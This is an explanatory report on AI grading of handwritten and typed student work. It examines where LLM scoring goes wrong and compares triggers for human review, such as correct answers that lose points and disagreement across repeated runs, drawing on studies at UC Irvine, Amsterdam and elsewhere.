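# Sending automatically scored work to human review: warning signs and decision rules

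## How automated scoring works and where a person steps in

Automated scoring uses software to assign points to a person's answer. For open questions, where a student writes out a derivation, a paragraph or a program, the software is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model compares the answer with a rubric, the written criteria for awarding points. Schools and universities that score this way often have staff check some of the scores. Checking every score would take up much of the time saved, so they need a way to choose which ones to check.

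One calculus answer shows why it is hard to choose which scores a person should review. Students taking a quiz at UC Irvine had to find the sum of the infinite series with terms 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³, starting at n = 3, for 3 points. One student wrote (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3), which equals the correct sum, 4/243, but left some odd notation around it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* that a language model with a point-by-point rubric gave the answer 2 points. It took off half a point because the notation around the first term was confusing, and another half because the student had neither simplified the fraction nor justified a limit. A second call with a looser rubric gave 3 points, as did the teaching assistant. A reader cannot tell from the 2 alone whether the student made a mistake, the software misread the page, or the rubric required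 something the instructor did not care about.

### From the page to a total

Typed answers go to the model unchanged. Handwritten answers must first be scanned or photographed, which can introduce errors. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) scored 1,752 copies from a Belgian engineering entrance examination after cropping a fixed box from each scanned page. If a student crosses out the box and continues in the margin, the model doesn't receive the text in the margin.

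The next step is transcription, which turns the marks on the page into text and formulas. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' grades with instructors' grades on each rubric item and sorted every disagreement by cause. For the best model, 87% of the errors came from misreading the page and the rest from misapplying the rubric. Blurred and sideways photographs caused many of the misreadings. The models sometimes filled gaps with invented text, which raised the score because it could resemble the reference solution. Transcription can also correct a student's mistake. One UC Irvine student wrote 3 + 2 = 6, and in one of three runs the transcript read 3 + 2 = 5. An explicit instruction not to correct anything stopped this in that example, though rare cases remained elsewhere.

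Some newer systems give the image directly to a model that reads and scores it in a single call, so diagrams don't have to be put into words before scoring. The model still has to read the page correctly, however, and a person checking the score may have no separate transcript to compare it with.

A third source of errors is human mistakes in the rubric and the instructions around it. A rubric may omit a valid method or leave a convention unspecified. A single sentence in the instructions can do more harm than either. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly" for three models scoring a programming exam. Two of the three then gave nearly every student zero.

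The model is then called to check whether the work meets each criterion. Schaus and Ronval illustrate this step with a trigonometric equation worth 8 points, split into five yes-or-no criteria worth 2, 2, 1.5, 2 and 0.5. In their sample answer, the student transforms and factors the equation correctly and solves one of the two resulting cases. In the other case, the student takes a square root but forgets the negative root. The model returns four yeses and one no, so the student loses 2 points. Mistakes at this step include rejecting an equivalent form of the right answer and crediting a formula that only looks like the expected one.

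Ordinary code adds up the points (2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6) because models have mishandled scores. Kortemeyer (2026) recalls in *What a difference two years make* that an older model, asked for 22 separate item scores on a physics problem, frequently left some out or returned impossible values. His current program checks that every criterion appears exactly once with a permitted value, and computes the total exactly. Such checks catch a missing item or a wrong sum, but not a point that the model should not have awarded.

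### Partial credit and the reference grade

A misread digit can be checked against what the student wrote, but partial credit (a score above zero and below the maximum for work that is partly right) often has no single correct value. The trigonometry answer earned its last half point for stating the solution set clearly, although the set was incomplete. It would be hard to fault a grader who gave 5.5 because a solution set should contain all the solutions.

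Instructors differ in how much reasoning they want to see and how readily they give the benefit of the doubt when a step is missing. To reflect this difference, Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, wrote strict and liberal instructions for scoring a discrete mathematics exam. The strict version penalised missing justifications and ambiguous notation, while the liberal version credited valid ideas despite imperfect presentation. They treat the two as different interpretations of partial credit and don't consider either the correct one. The liberal scores were closer to the human grades on average for all six model configurations tested. The study used at most 28 submissions from one exam, so this result may reflect little more than the habits of those particular graders.

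How finely a rubric divides credit also affects the score. Yu and colleagues describe an answer about the local maximum of x/(x² + 9) in which the student got the derivative wrong, found one of two critical points and never computed the maximum value. The teaching assistant, who used a few coarse score levels, gave 2 points, while the model, which added up credit for each criterion, gave 5. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible.

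Graders can disagree even when they share a detailed rubric. When two reviewers at UC Irvine applied the same criteria to 171 answers, they gave identical scores on about 45% of them. That set was deliberately difficult, so agreement would probably be higher on routine work. Graders also disagree on typed work, so bad handwriting is not the only cause. In the programming exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, two people independently graded typed code from each of 570 students, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The average gap ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points across the ten pairs of graders.

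Automated scores are usually compared with a reference grade, the grade a human gave the same answer. The reference grade can itself be wrong, and not only because graders judge differently. When Schaus and Ronval looked into the largest gaps between model and human scores, they found several where the human had clicked the wrong box, for instance giving full marks to a blank page because "100% correct" sat next to "question not answered". Students who lost points to such slips generally got them back when they reviewed their graded copies, while students who gained points didn't report the mistake. The remaining clerical errors therefore tend to favor students, and a model that correctly gives the blank page zero is counted as having made a large error.

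### Four outcomes

Most systems use triggers to choose which scores a person reviews. A trigger is a condition that flags a scored answer for review, such as a correct final value with less than full credit. If an answer meets no such condition, its score stands without a check and is called "accepted". As Kortemeyer stresses for his own exam, acceptance does not establish that the score is correct.

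A trigger either sends a score to human review or doesn't, and the score is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented. "Wrong" means the automated score differs from the reference grade by at least half a point.

| | Score wrong | Score right | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Accepted | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

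The 60 flagged and wrong scores are the ones the trigger exists for, provided the reviewer then puts them right. The 90 flagged and right scores cost reviewing time and change nothing. The 810 accepted and right scores are the saving. The 40 accepted and wrong scores reach students as they are. Four measures follow:

- Coverage, the share of scores accepted without review, is 850/1,000, or 85%.
- Accepted-score error, the error rate among accepted scores only, is 40/850, or 4.7%. The technical literature calls it selective risk.
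- The share of flags that are useful is 60/150, or 40%.
- The share of errors caught is 60/100, or 60%.

This trigger is much better than picking 150 answers to review at random, which would catch about 15 of the 100 errors and leave 10% of the accepted scores wrong.

Accepted-score error and the share of errors missed are linked. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), a study of how to check language models' own answers to mathematics problems, proves an identity that also applies to automated scoring. It states that accepted-score error equals the overall error rate times the share of errors missed, divided by coverage. Here that is 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.85, again 4.7%. If two triggers flag the same number of answers from the same class, the one that catches more errors must also leave the lower accepted-score error, so reporting these as separate successes counts the same improvement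 twice.

Comparisons across classes are less safe. Suppose the same trigger runs on an easier quiz where only 20 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and it still catches 60% of the wrong scores and flags 10% of the right ones. It then flags 12 wrong scores and 98 right ones. Only 11% of the flagged scores are wrong, down from 40%. Reviewers may well conclude that the trigger has stopped working, even though the error rate among accepted scores has fallen to 0.9%.

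An error rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. The rate in the table is 4.7% whether each of the 40 accepted errors is half a point or three points, but the average error per accepted score rises from about 0.02 points to 0.14. For this reason, "accepted-score error" sometimes means the average point error, and readers have to check which measure a study reports.

Kortemeyer measures coverage in rubric judgments, each of which applies one criterion to one student's work, so a problem part with four criteria counts four times as much as a part with one. He warns against treating coverage as a measure of time saved, because a small feature of a diagram may take longer to check than a line of arithmetic. Total scores can also hide errors. If a human credits the first two of four one-point criteria and the model credits the last two, both give 2 points even though they disagree on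 every criterion.

In practice, staff see only part of the table. Reviewing the 150 flagged answers shows them the split between 60 and 90, and they can find coverage by counting. Nobody has reviewed the other 850, so staff can't tell the 40 errors among them from the 810 good scores. The share of errors caught and the accepted-score error both depend on the number of errors in that unreviewed group. To estimate it, staff need an audit sample, which is a set of answers drawn at random for human grading whether or not a trigger flagged them.

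### Separate triggers and a single rule

Systems tend to accumulate triggers for human review because each one catches something the others miss. Yu and colleagues flagged answers when a correct final result received less than full credit and when repeated runs disagreed in a particular way. They describe these triggers as "simple, manually designed heuristics rather than a unified decision rule".

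Suppose a reviewer has time to check one more answer and must choose between the series answer from the beginning, which has the correct value but is missing a point, and a 5-point answer that received 5, 3 and 3 in three runs. The two triggers can't be compared on a common scale, because one is a yes and the other is a spread in points, and neither measures how likely the score is to be wrong. Kortemeyer makes the same complaint about the review signals used on his physics exam. None of them is a calibrated probability, one for which scores held with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For typed science answers, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, also found their signals "not directly comparable" and trained a classifier to combine them into one probability. However, they had reduced every answer to correct or incorrect,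 so their method doesn't deal with partial credit.

Triggers also ignore how much an error matters and how long a review takes. A missing half point meets the same condition on a weekly quiz as at the pass mark of an entrance examination, whether the answer takes ten seconds or five minutes to check. Measuring each trigger's error rate alone also does not give the error rate of the whole set. Two triggers that each flag 150 of 1,000 answers may together flag anything from 150 to 300, depending on how far they overlap, and the errors they catch may overlap to a different degree. Adding a trigger can never raise coverage, the share of answers scored without review, and without the combined figures nobody can tell whether the extra reviews are worthwhile.

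Deferral means leaving the decision on a score to a person instead of accepting the automated score. A trigger defers when a single condition is met. A deferral rule is one function that takes all the evidence on an answer (the final value, the spread between runs, the legibility of the scan, the points at stake) and returns accept or defer. If built and tested against human grades, such a rule would provide three things the separate triggers lack, namely a common scale for ranking cases, a way to weigh the expected harm of a wrong score against the cost of review, and a measured error rate for the scores it accepts. The rule could still use the old triggers as evidence. For example, a correct final value with a missing point would still count towards review, but would no longer be enough on its own to decide it.

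## Checking a score against the answer: correct answers that lose points

Software can often confirm a correct final answer more easily than it can decide how many points the working deserves. One trigger for human review, from the calculus quizzes at UC Irvine, relies on this difference by flagging work that has a correct final answer but less than full credit. How many errors it can find depends on which kinds of scoring errors occur, which Yu and colleagues documented in some detail.

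### The UC Irvine quizzes

The university's single-variable calculus courses, Math 2A and Math 2B, enrol around 2,000 students. Mao and Yu (2025) cited the resulting grading burden when they presented the project at a department seminar. The published study covers quiz answers from nearly 800 students. The quizzes counted for about 10% of the course grade. The teaching assistants' scores remained official, so automated mistakes did not change anyone's grade.

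GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcribed the pages, and a second model call scored the transcript. The team also tried Mathpix, a commercial formula reader, but it made more mistakes on the published samples. For scoring, they compared GPT-4.1-mini with o3-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. On 171 difficult answers, two reviewers usually found the two models' scores equally close to their own. When they differed, o3-mini's score was more often the closer one. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so current models may have lower error rates than those reported below.

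An early answer sheet let students leave answer areas blank, and the transcribing model sometimes filled them with invented text despite instructions not to. The redesigned sheet has one box for the solution and another for the final answer, which also lets software find the result in a fixed place. The system scored answers under more than one rubric and kept the highest score, a policy the team calls the max-rule. In the published example, a fixed rubric awards points for each component, while a flexible one awards them for coherent reasoning and allows any equivalent form.

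Yu and colleagues compared 3,945 automated scores with those of the teaching assistants. The automated scores were 0.40 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12, and they were lower on nine of the ten quizzes. On each quiz, 68% to 86% of the automated scores were within one point of the assistant's. When the automated score was lower by a point or more, the team attributed most of the gaps to transcription errors or lenient human grading.

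A separate group of graduate, undergraduate and advanced high school students reviewed 3,851 answers using the same rubrics as the software. They rated 12.36% of the transcriptions problematic, and judged 79.79% of the evaluations fully correct, 9.55% acceptable and 10.67% incorrect. More than 90% of the automated scores were within one point of the reviewers' scores, and the differences centred on zero. Since the software did not tend to score lower than these reviewers, the results suggest that part of the 0.40-point gap arose because the rubrics were stricter than the assistants' usual grading. But the reviewers were checking the software's output as they scored, which may have drawn their scores towards it.

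The team also excluded some of the worst input from these figures: pages that the software could not process, often because students had written outside the boxes, and one class section whose scans had stray lines across them.

### Why the lost points are suspicious

A student who reaches 4/243 has probably done most of the work correctly, because few people would guess that value. If the score is below the maximum, either the working has a defect or the scoring went wrong. The UC Irvine examples include several kinds of scoring failure.

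The most obvious reason a correct answer loses points is that the handwriting is misread. One student showed that the alternating series with terms (−1)ⁿ/√n converges and named the correct test. Mathpix garbled the faint handwriting and lost part of the test's name, so the scoring model took off 1 of 4 points. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the same page perfectly. Final-answer boxes can also be misread, and a short entry gives little context for working out what the student meant. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed another student's "divergent" as "Dirugnt" in the box, though it had read the word correctly in the solution. The scoring model still interpreted the misspelling correctly. A misread digit would have been harder to interpret, so the rubric guidance allows for a small discrepancy in the box when the solution clearly supports the right value.

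A correct answer can also lose points for untidy presentation. A student integrating s ln s began with an unhelpful choice of parts, left the attempt on the page, and then solved the problem correctly. GPT-4.1-mini gave 2 points out of 3 because of the abandoned attempt. After the team added an instruction to ignore such false starts, the model gave full credit. Other models make similar errors outside calculus. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for advanced proofs, has a category for errors in which models reject valid proofs because of omitted routine steps or harmless flaws in presentation.

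The rubric may also leave out the student's method. Apart from misreadings, the UC Irvine reviewers found two main kinds of error, and one was penalising valid methods that the rubric did not list. A correct final answer is useful evidence here because it doesn't depend on which methods the rubric lists.

The geometric series from the start of the report shows how a reviewer might examine such a case. The student's first term was 2²/3⁶ = 4/729 and the ratio was 2/3, so the sum was (4/729)/(1/3) = 12/729 = 4/243, which is correct. The fixed rubric allotted one point each for the ratio, the first term and the summation. The model awarded 1, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively.

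Neither half-point deduction has much support in the rubric. The criterion for the first term doesn't mention notation, and the model had marked the term itself correct. The summation criterion requires a value that simplifies to 4/243, and the student's value does. It appears to require a justified limit only from students who work through partial sums, whereas this student applied the formula a/(1 − r) directly. Because the system keeps the higher score, the final score was the flexible rubric's 3 points, which left no lost points to flag. The trigger therefore matters only for correct answers that lose points under every rubric.

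### Deciding that an answer is correct

As a procedure, the trigger is short:

1. Take the result from the final-answer box, or from the last line of the solution if the box is empty.
2. Test whether it is mathematically equivalent to the answer key.
3. If it is equivalent and the score is below the maximum, flag the answer and show the reviewer which criteria lost points.
4. Otherwise, leave the score to any other triggers.

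This check can fail if the software can't find the student's answer or misreads it. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) reports that students' work on a large first-year exam did not always appear in the region meant for it. If software misreads a correct answer of 4/243 in the answer box as 4/248, the lost points match an apparently wrong answer, so nothing triggers a review. Comparing the box with the last line of the solution would catch some of these cases.

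The second step is difficult because a correct answer can be written in more than one way. Comparing the text of the two answers would reject the series answer above, because (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3) and 4/243 are equal but written differently. Developers of AI models face the same problem when they automatically check models' answers to mathematics questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one widely available checker that relies mainly on text matching and others that interpret the formulas. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based checkers reject because of a space in "2 x" or a plus sign in front of infinity.

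Computer algebra offers a better test. STACK, an online system for assessing mathematics, subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does for the series answer. Sets and lists can't be subtracted this way, so they need other tests. The algebraic test can also fail when two expressions are equal. For example, ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) equals 2, but STACK's test cannot establish this. STACK's developers recommend comparing decimals numerically, because the algebraic test can fail to match even 452 and 4.52 × 10².

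Equivalence may also be too weak a standard. If the question asks for a simplified fraction, the unsimplified series answer should lose points. STACK has a stricter test that allows only reordering and regrouping of sums and products, and that test would treat the two forms as different.

A language model can judge equivalence more flexibly, but it makes its own errors. Levine and colleagues found that some models miscalculated when students gave rounded decimals instead of exact fractions, and so marked correct answers wrong. In the comparisons in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the OpenAI model o3 made the opposite mistake and accepted partially correct sets, while a rule-based library struggled with disjoint ranges and questions with several valid tuples. If a judge accepts an incomplete set of solutions, the trigger will flag a student who lost points for the missing ones. If the judge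 is too strict, underscored answers will pass without review.

### What the trigger flags and what it misses

Many correct answers lose points for good reason. A 6-point limit question at UC Irvine required students to show complete work, and under its instructions a correct answer without justification would receive no points. A rule that flags correct answers with lost points would send every student who wrote only the correct limit to review, and the reviewer would confirm each zero. The same problem arises when the answer is easy to guess, as on a question that asks whether a series converges, where a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

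Some rubrics routinely take points from correct answers. One in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) gives the final answer only 10% of the credit, and withholds even that if the work is largely incorrect. Another 10% is for mathematical notation. Under this rubric, a correct answer determines little of the score, so it is common for one to lose a point. Sending these cases to review is more informative when the answer is hard to guess and the rubric ignores style. Exempting points lost for a missing justification would make the trigger more selective, but it could miss cases where the scoring model overlooked a justification that was there.

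It is unknown how often the flags at UC Irvine were useful. The paper describes the trigger as part of the experiments in one place and as a planned fallback in another. The evaluation doesn't report how many answers were flagged or how many errors were found among them. It also doesn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, so readers can't use the published figures to work out how often a correct answer that lost points had been misgraded.

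The trigger's other weakness is that it can find only scores that are too low. That still covers much of the disagreement at UC Irvine, where automated scores below the teaching assistants' accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total point difference. Weighted by the number of answers, the quizzes' average absolute gap was about 0.70 points and the average signed gap was −0.40, so the downward part was (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55 points per answer and the upward part was 0.15. Some of the lower scores were legitimate, however, and others went to students with wrong final answers, whose work the trigger doesn't flag.

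Other systems tend to score too high. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, compared his own grades on 20 handwritten computer graphics exams with those from Claude Opus 4.6. The automated totals were on average 0.68 marks too high out of 20, with an average absolute difference of 0.85. By the same calculation, overscoring accounts for 0.77 of the 0.85 marks, or about 90%. The sample is small and has only one human grader, but a check for low scores would have found very little in it.

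The same model can score below human graders on one exam and above them on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Schaus and Ronval used for their entrance examination, averaged below the human graders in geometry, trigonometry and algebra, and slightly above them in analysis. The smaller GLM 5.3 Flash exceeded the human average in analysis by 4.85 points out of 50. Staff would need to know whether their own system tends to score too low or too high before relying on a check that catches only one of these errors.

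At UC Irvine, the reviewers also found undue leniency, mostly towards explanations that followed the expected steps but contained incorrect reasoning. Keeping the highest score makes this more likely. As an invented example, suppose two rubrics each score 10% of answers too low and 5% too high, with independent errors. The kept score is too low only if both scores are, which happens 1% of the time, but too high if either is, which happens 9.75% of the time. Two calls on the same transcript will share many errors, so the real shift would be smaller, but it can only be upwards.

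Yu and colleagues report that the max-rule matched the teaching assistants' scores best in their experiments, though they did not compare it exhaustively with alternatives. This is weak support for the rule because the assistants graded more generously than the software, so almost any policy that raised scores would have improved agreement. They also note that the flexible rubric sometimes gives the lower score, when individual steps are right but the solution as a whole is inconsistent. The max-rule discards the lower score in those cases.

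### The mirror check

A system can also look for overscoring by flagging answers that received full credit but have a wrong final result. If the rubric requires a correct result for full marks, such a score contradicts the rubric, and most flags should point to a real problem. The score itself may still be right if the equivalence test failed, the answer key is wrong, or the scoring model correctly allowed for a misread character in the answer box.

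The two checks together cover half of the possible combinations:

| | Full credit | Less than full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | Accepted, even if the reasoning is wrong | Flagged by the correct-answer trigger |
| Final answer wrong | Flagged by the mirror check | Accepted, whether the partial credit is too high or too low |

The lower right cell contains much of the partial-credit grading, including the local-maximum answer that the software gave 5 points and the teaching assistant gave 2. Neither check would have flagged that answer.

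Invented or corrected text can also make the mirror check fail. In the transcript that changed 3 + 2 = 6 to 3 + 2 = 5, the new value was the correct limit, so software reading that transcript would not flag full marks as an error. Yu and colleagues reported unwanted corrections in under 2% of samples after they told the model not to make them. The invented text that Levine and colleagues found carries the same risk, and for Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly awarded rubric items outnumbered wrongly withheld ones by 2.5 to 1. Comparing the answer box with a separate reading of the original image would help, unless both readings made the same mistake.

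### Checks that need no answer key

Proofs and sketches often have no single result to compare with a key, but software can still check for impossible or unexplained scores. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) describes several such checks in a system for short quizzes at the University of Ljubljana. Before scoring, a model call determines which questions the student has answered, and unanswered ones receive zero. The team added this step after models occasionally invented content for blank regions. Each scored question must then end with a line in a fixed numerical format, and the exam total must equal the sum of the question scores. The system flags inconsistencies for a person to resolve.

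Schaus and Ronval suggest flagging unexpected zeros because the student may have continued outside the scanned box. They also suggest flagging answers in which the model detects a pointer to another page. Flagging zeros works better for a student who scored well on the other questions, since a zero can be correct.

Software can also compare the score with the written feedback. The series answer lost half the point for its first term even though the feedback called that term correct, and software could flag this conflict without knowing the sum. Sometimes the feedback contradicts itself. When a student at UC Irvine substituted u = cos² t in an integral, the model's feedback said that this does not imply sin² t = 1 − u because sin² t = 1 − cos² t, but substituting u into that identity gives the student's equation. Explicit instructions about logical consistency made such cases less common.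 Yu and colleagues suggest using a second model call to re-examine the explanation, but leave this for future work.

Sapkota and Murshed propose a broader audit. Their design first keeps each score within the permitted range and the rubric's point caps. A model then compares randomly grouped answers to the same question and flags unsupported feedback, scores that don't fit the rubric, and similar reasoning that earned different credit. The flagged cases go into a queue ranked by severity, effect on the score and confidence. Their experiment tested the scoring but not the audit, so the audit's error rate is unknown.

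All these checks can pass an answer that the model misread in a consistent way. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,334 handwritten solutions from a circuit analysis course and found many transcription errors behind plausible grades. Errors stayed hidden when the rubric did not cover the misread part, and they did more damage as the grading became finer. The team had experts summarise the error patterns from one group of students, then used those patterns to search other students' transcripts for likely misreadings. In their case study, 3.3% of assignments went to human graders and the rest to GPT-5.1. This approach can find a misreading even when the score, the answer and the feedback all agree, but someone must first collect and check enough transcripts to learn the patterns.

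### The missing rule

Yu and colleagues call their triggers heuristics and write that "we do not yet have a systematic method" for deciding when to check or defer. They suggest that a unified rule could build on research into learned deferral, risk-averse decisions under uncertainty and fair abstention. They write that applying this research to partial credit on transcribed handwriting, when no grade is known to be right, "remains open."

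They plan to release part of their data in two forms. One will have corrected transcriptions and reference grades approved by instructors or teaching assistants. The other will keep the original transcripts, including mistakes, and the reviewers' verdicts, so that researchers can test rules for sending answers to human review. They expect to need much more conservative human checks for midterms and finals than they used on the quizzes, because a wrong score would harm a student more.

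## Checking whether repeated runs agree

When work ends in a wrong result, an answer key can't show whether 2 out of 5 is the right score. Another trigger used at UC Irvine doesn't need an answer key. The software scores the same answer several times, and if the scores disagree in a particular way, the answer goes to a person.

### Why the score changes

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Grading prompts often ask for an explanation before the score, so a small early difference in the explanation can change the score. If the student's first term is described as "unclear" at the start of one run and "correct" at the start of another, the two scores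 may well differ by half a point.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it, because rounding can differ between calls and change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Users can't set the temperature on some reasoning models, including o3-mini.

There are several ways to measure the disagreement. Suppose software scores two answers to a 4-point question five times each:

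| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scores | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| Share of runs giving the commonest score | 80% | 60% |
| Average distance from the commonest score | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For answer A, four scores lie 0.6 above the mean and one lies 2.4 below it, so the average squared distance is (4 × 0.36 + 5.76)/5 = 1.44 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The last row averages the unsquared distances from the most common score, which is 3 for both answers. This gives 3/5 for A and 2/5 for B.

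The measures rank the two answers differently. A rule that flags answers when fewer than 70% of runs agree would send B to a reviewer and accept A, even though one run gave A a zero. A rule that flags standard deviations above 1 would do the opposite. The zero may be a mistake that the other four runs avoided, or it may come from the only run that detected a serious error. B looks more like an ordinary borderline case, on which two people might also differ by a point.

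The number of runs matters as well. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of giving a borderline answer the lower of two scores. Three runs will all agree 37% of the time, so the answer will often look settled when it isn't. Five runs will all agree 17% of the time, and twenty runs less than 0.1%.

### Three runs at UC Irvine

Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini three times each on the set of 171 difficult answers, using the same transcripts each time. The standard deviation averaged 0.083 points for GPT-4.1-mini, which ran at a temperature near zero, and 0.319 for o3-mini.

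The fourfold difference comes mostly from how much o3-mini's scores varied, since the two models' scores varied about equally often. GPT-4.1-mini gave three identical scores on 77% of the answers and o3-mini on 73%. For the remaining answers, dividing each model's average standard deviation by the share of answers whose scores varied gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.16 for o3-mini. When two of three scores match, a standard deviation of 1.16 means the third is at least two points away.

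When the reviewers saw a difference, they more often preferred o3-mini, the less consistent model, so a low standard deviation can't be used to choose between models. Standard deviation may still help identify doubtful answers from a single model.

For o3-mini, the team kept the score and feedback from the run whose score was closest to the mean of the three. One reviewer judged that this improved accuracy in 62% of cases and the other in 51%. For most of the 45 answers whose scores varied, two of the three runs gave the same score, and in those cases the rule picks the same score as a majority vote.

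The team flags an answer for human review if exactly one of the three runs gives full credit. Three invented sets of scores on a 4-point question show how this works:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Score kept | Flagged? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.47 | 3 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.47 | 4 | No |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.25 | 2 | No |

In the first case, the student would lose a point although one run found nothing wrong, so human review makes sense. The second case has the same spread, but one run found a fault that the other two missed or excused, and the student keeps full marks. Like the correct-answer trigger, this rule mostly protects students from losing points unfairly and does little about scores that are too high. The third case has by far the widest spread but passes without review because no run gave full credit.

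Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues describe the trigger more broadly, as "high variance across repeated runs", and say they treat answers with three different scores conservatively, for example by flagging them. Flagging them would send an answer scored 3, 2, 0 to review, but not one scored 3, 3, 0. Only five of the 171 answers received three different scores from o3-mini, so this would add little review time. Yu and colleagues don't report how many answers the full-credit rule flagged or how many of those scores were wrong.

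### Five runs on physics explanations

An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (Chen and Wan, 2024; journal version 2025), measured how many errors such a check finds. GPT-4o scored written explanations from two introductory physics exams at the University of Central Florida. Each rubric had three yes-or-no items, and the model scored every explanation five times. The most common set of three decisions became the grade.

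Their grading confidence index is the normalised entropy of the five results:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 5

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave result i. The index is 0 when all five runs agree and 1 when all five differ. A 4–1 split gives 0.31 and a 3–2 split gives 0.42. Under Chen and Wan's suggested threshold of 0.4, an answer therefore goes to review unless at least four of the five runs agree.

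Each result is a full set of item decisions, so the index also picks up disagreements that leave the total unchanged. But it ignores how large a disagreement is, so a run that differs on one item counts the same as a run that differs on all three.

Chen and Wan counted a grade as potentially wrong if it differed from both human graders' grades. The table shows what the check missed on two of their questions. The counts are calculated from their percentages. The second question appears twice because they rewrote its rubric after looking at the model's errors.

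| Question and review rule | Answers reviewed | Errors missed | Accepted-score error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question 1, any disagreement | 27.1% | 4 of 13 | 5.7% |
| Question 1, fewer than four runs agree | 17.7% | 7 of 13 | 8.9% |
| Question 2, any disagreement | 37.3% | 4 of 16 | 7.7% |
| Question 2, fewer than four runs agree | 16.9% | 11 of 16 | 15.9% |
| Question 2 with new rubric, any disagreement | 21.7% | 3 of 7 | 4.6% |
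| Question 2 with new rubric, fewer than four runs agree | 10.8% | 4 of 7 | 5.4% |

The index is clearly better than chance. On the first question, reviewing 17.7% of the answers found 46.2% of the likely errors, but about one in eleven accepted grades was still likely to be wrong. Even a rule that reviewed every answer with any disagreement missed between a quarter and 43% of the errors, because all five runs gave the same wrong grade on those answers.

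On the second question, the model had been penalising students who left out an energy term that was zero or described a height in words instead of symbols. After Chen and Wan added explanations for such cases to the rubric, likely errors fell from 16 to 7, but unanimous errors only fell from 4 to 3. These numbers are very small, but if the pattern holds, improving a rubric mostly removes errors that repeated runs would have exposed, so comparing runs then finds a smaller share of the errors that remain.

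### Twenty runs on programming assignments

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale at the University of Amsterdam. Their method is called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation). They used answers from 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists. The course's five assignments contained 130 coding exercises and open questions, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 point in steps of 0.25.

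The procedure has four steps:

1. A model scores the answer 20 times.
2. The commonest score becomes the grade, and the share of runs that gave it becomes the certainty.
3. If the certainty is below a threshold, the answer is flagged.
4. A person grades the flagged answers again.

Four of the authors graded the answers independently, though one of them covered only the first and last assignments. The reference grade was the score they gave most often, and if scores tied, any of the tied scores counted as correct. Their grading app recorded how long each answer took, so the team could simulate the review step afterwards. They replaced each flagged score with one from a randomly chosen human grader, and separately calculated how long each grader would have needed to score all the flagged answers.

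They chose the threshold on the first assignment by maximising F1, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are useful:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of wrong scores that the rule flags, FP the number of right scores it flags, and FN the number of wrong scores it accepts. In the invented class of 1,000 answers from the first section, these were 60, 90 and 40, so F1 is 120/250, or 0.48. F1 gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed error, and a quarter-point error the same weight as a full-point one, which few instructors would choose to do.

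The best threshold varied between set-ups, with a median of 0.7. The team then applied this median to the other four assignments, flagging an answer if fewer than 14 of the 20 runs agreed. They tested three small models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b) and an ensemble that pooled their scores.

The ensemble did best, with about 93% of its scores correct after the simulated review, compared with 91% to 95% for the human graders. Between 84% and 91% of students' assignment grades fell within the range of the human grades, and none was off by more than 0.4 points on the Dutch ten-point scale. Without review, the ensemble's majority vote had marked one student 3.2 points too low.

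Korthals and colleagues summarise the saving as 40% to 90% of manual grading time. The highest savings came from the first assignment, on which they had tuned the thresholds, and from single models that flagged few answers. On the later assignments, the ensemble saved between 26% and 58%, which is the fairer figure for anyone who wants accuracy close to a human grader's. That range excludes the time needed to run the models.

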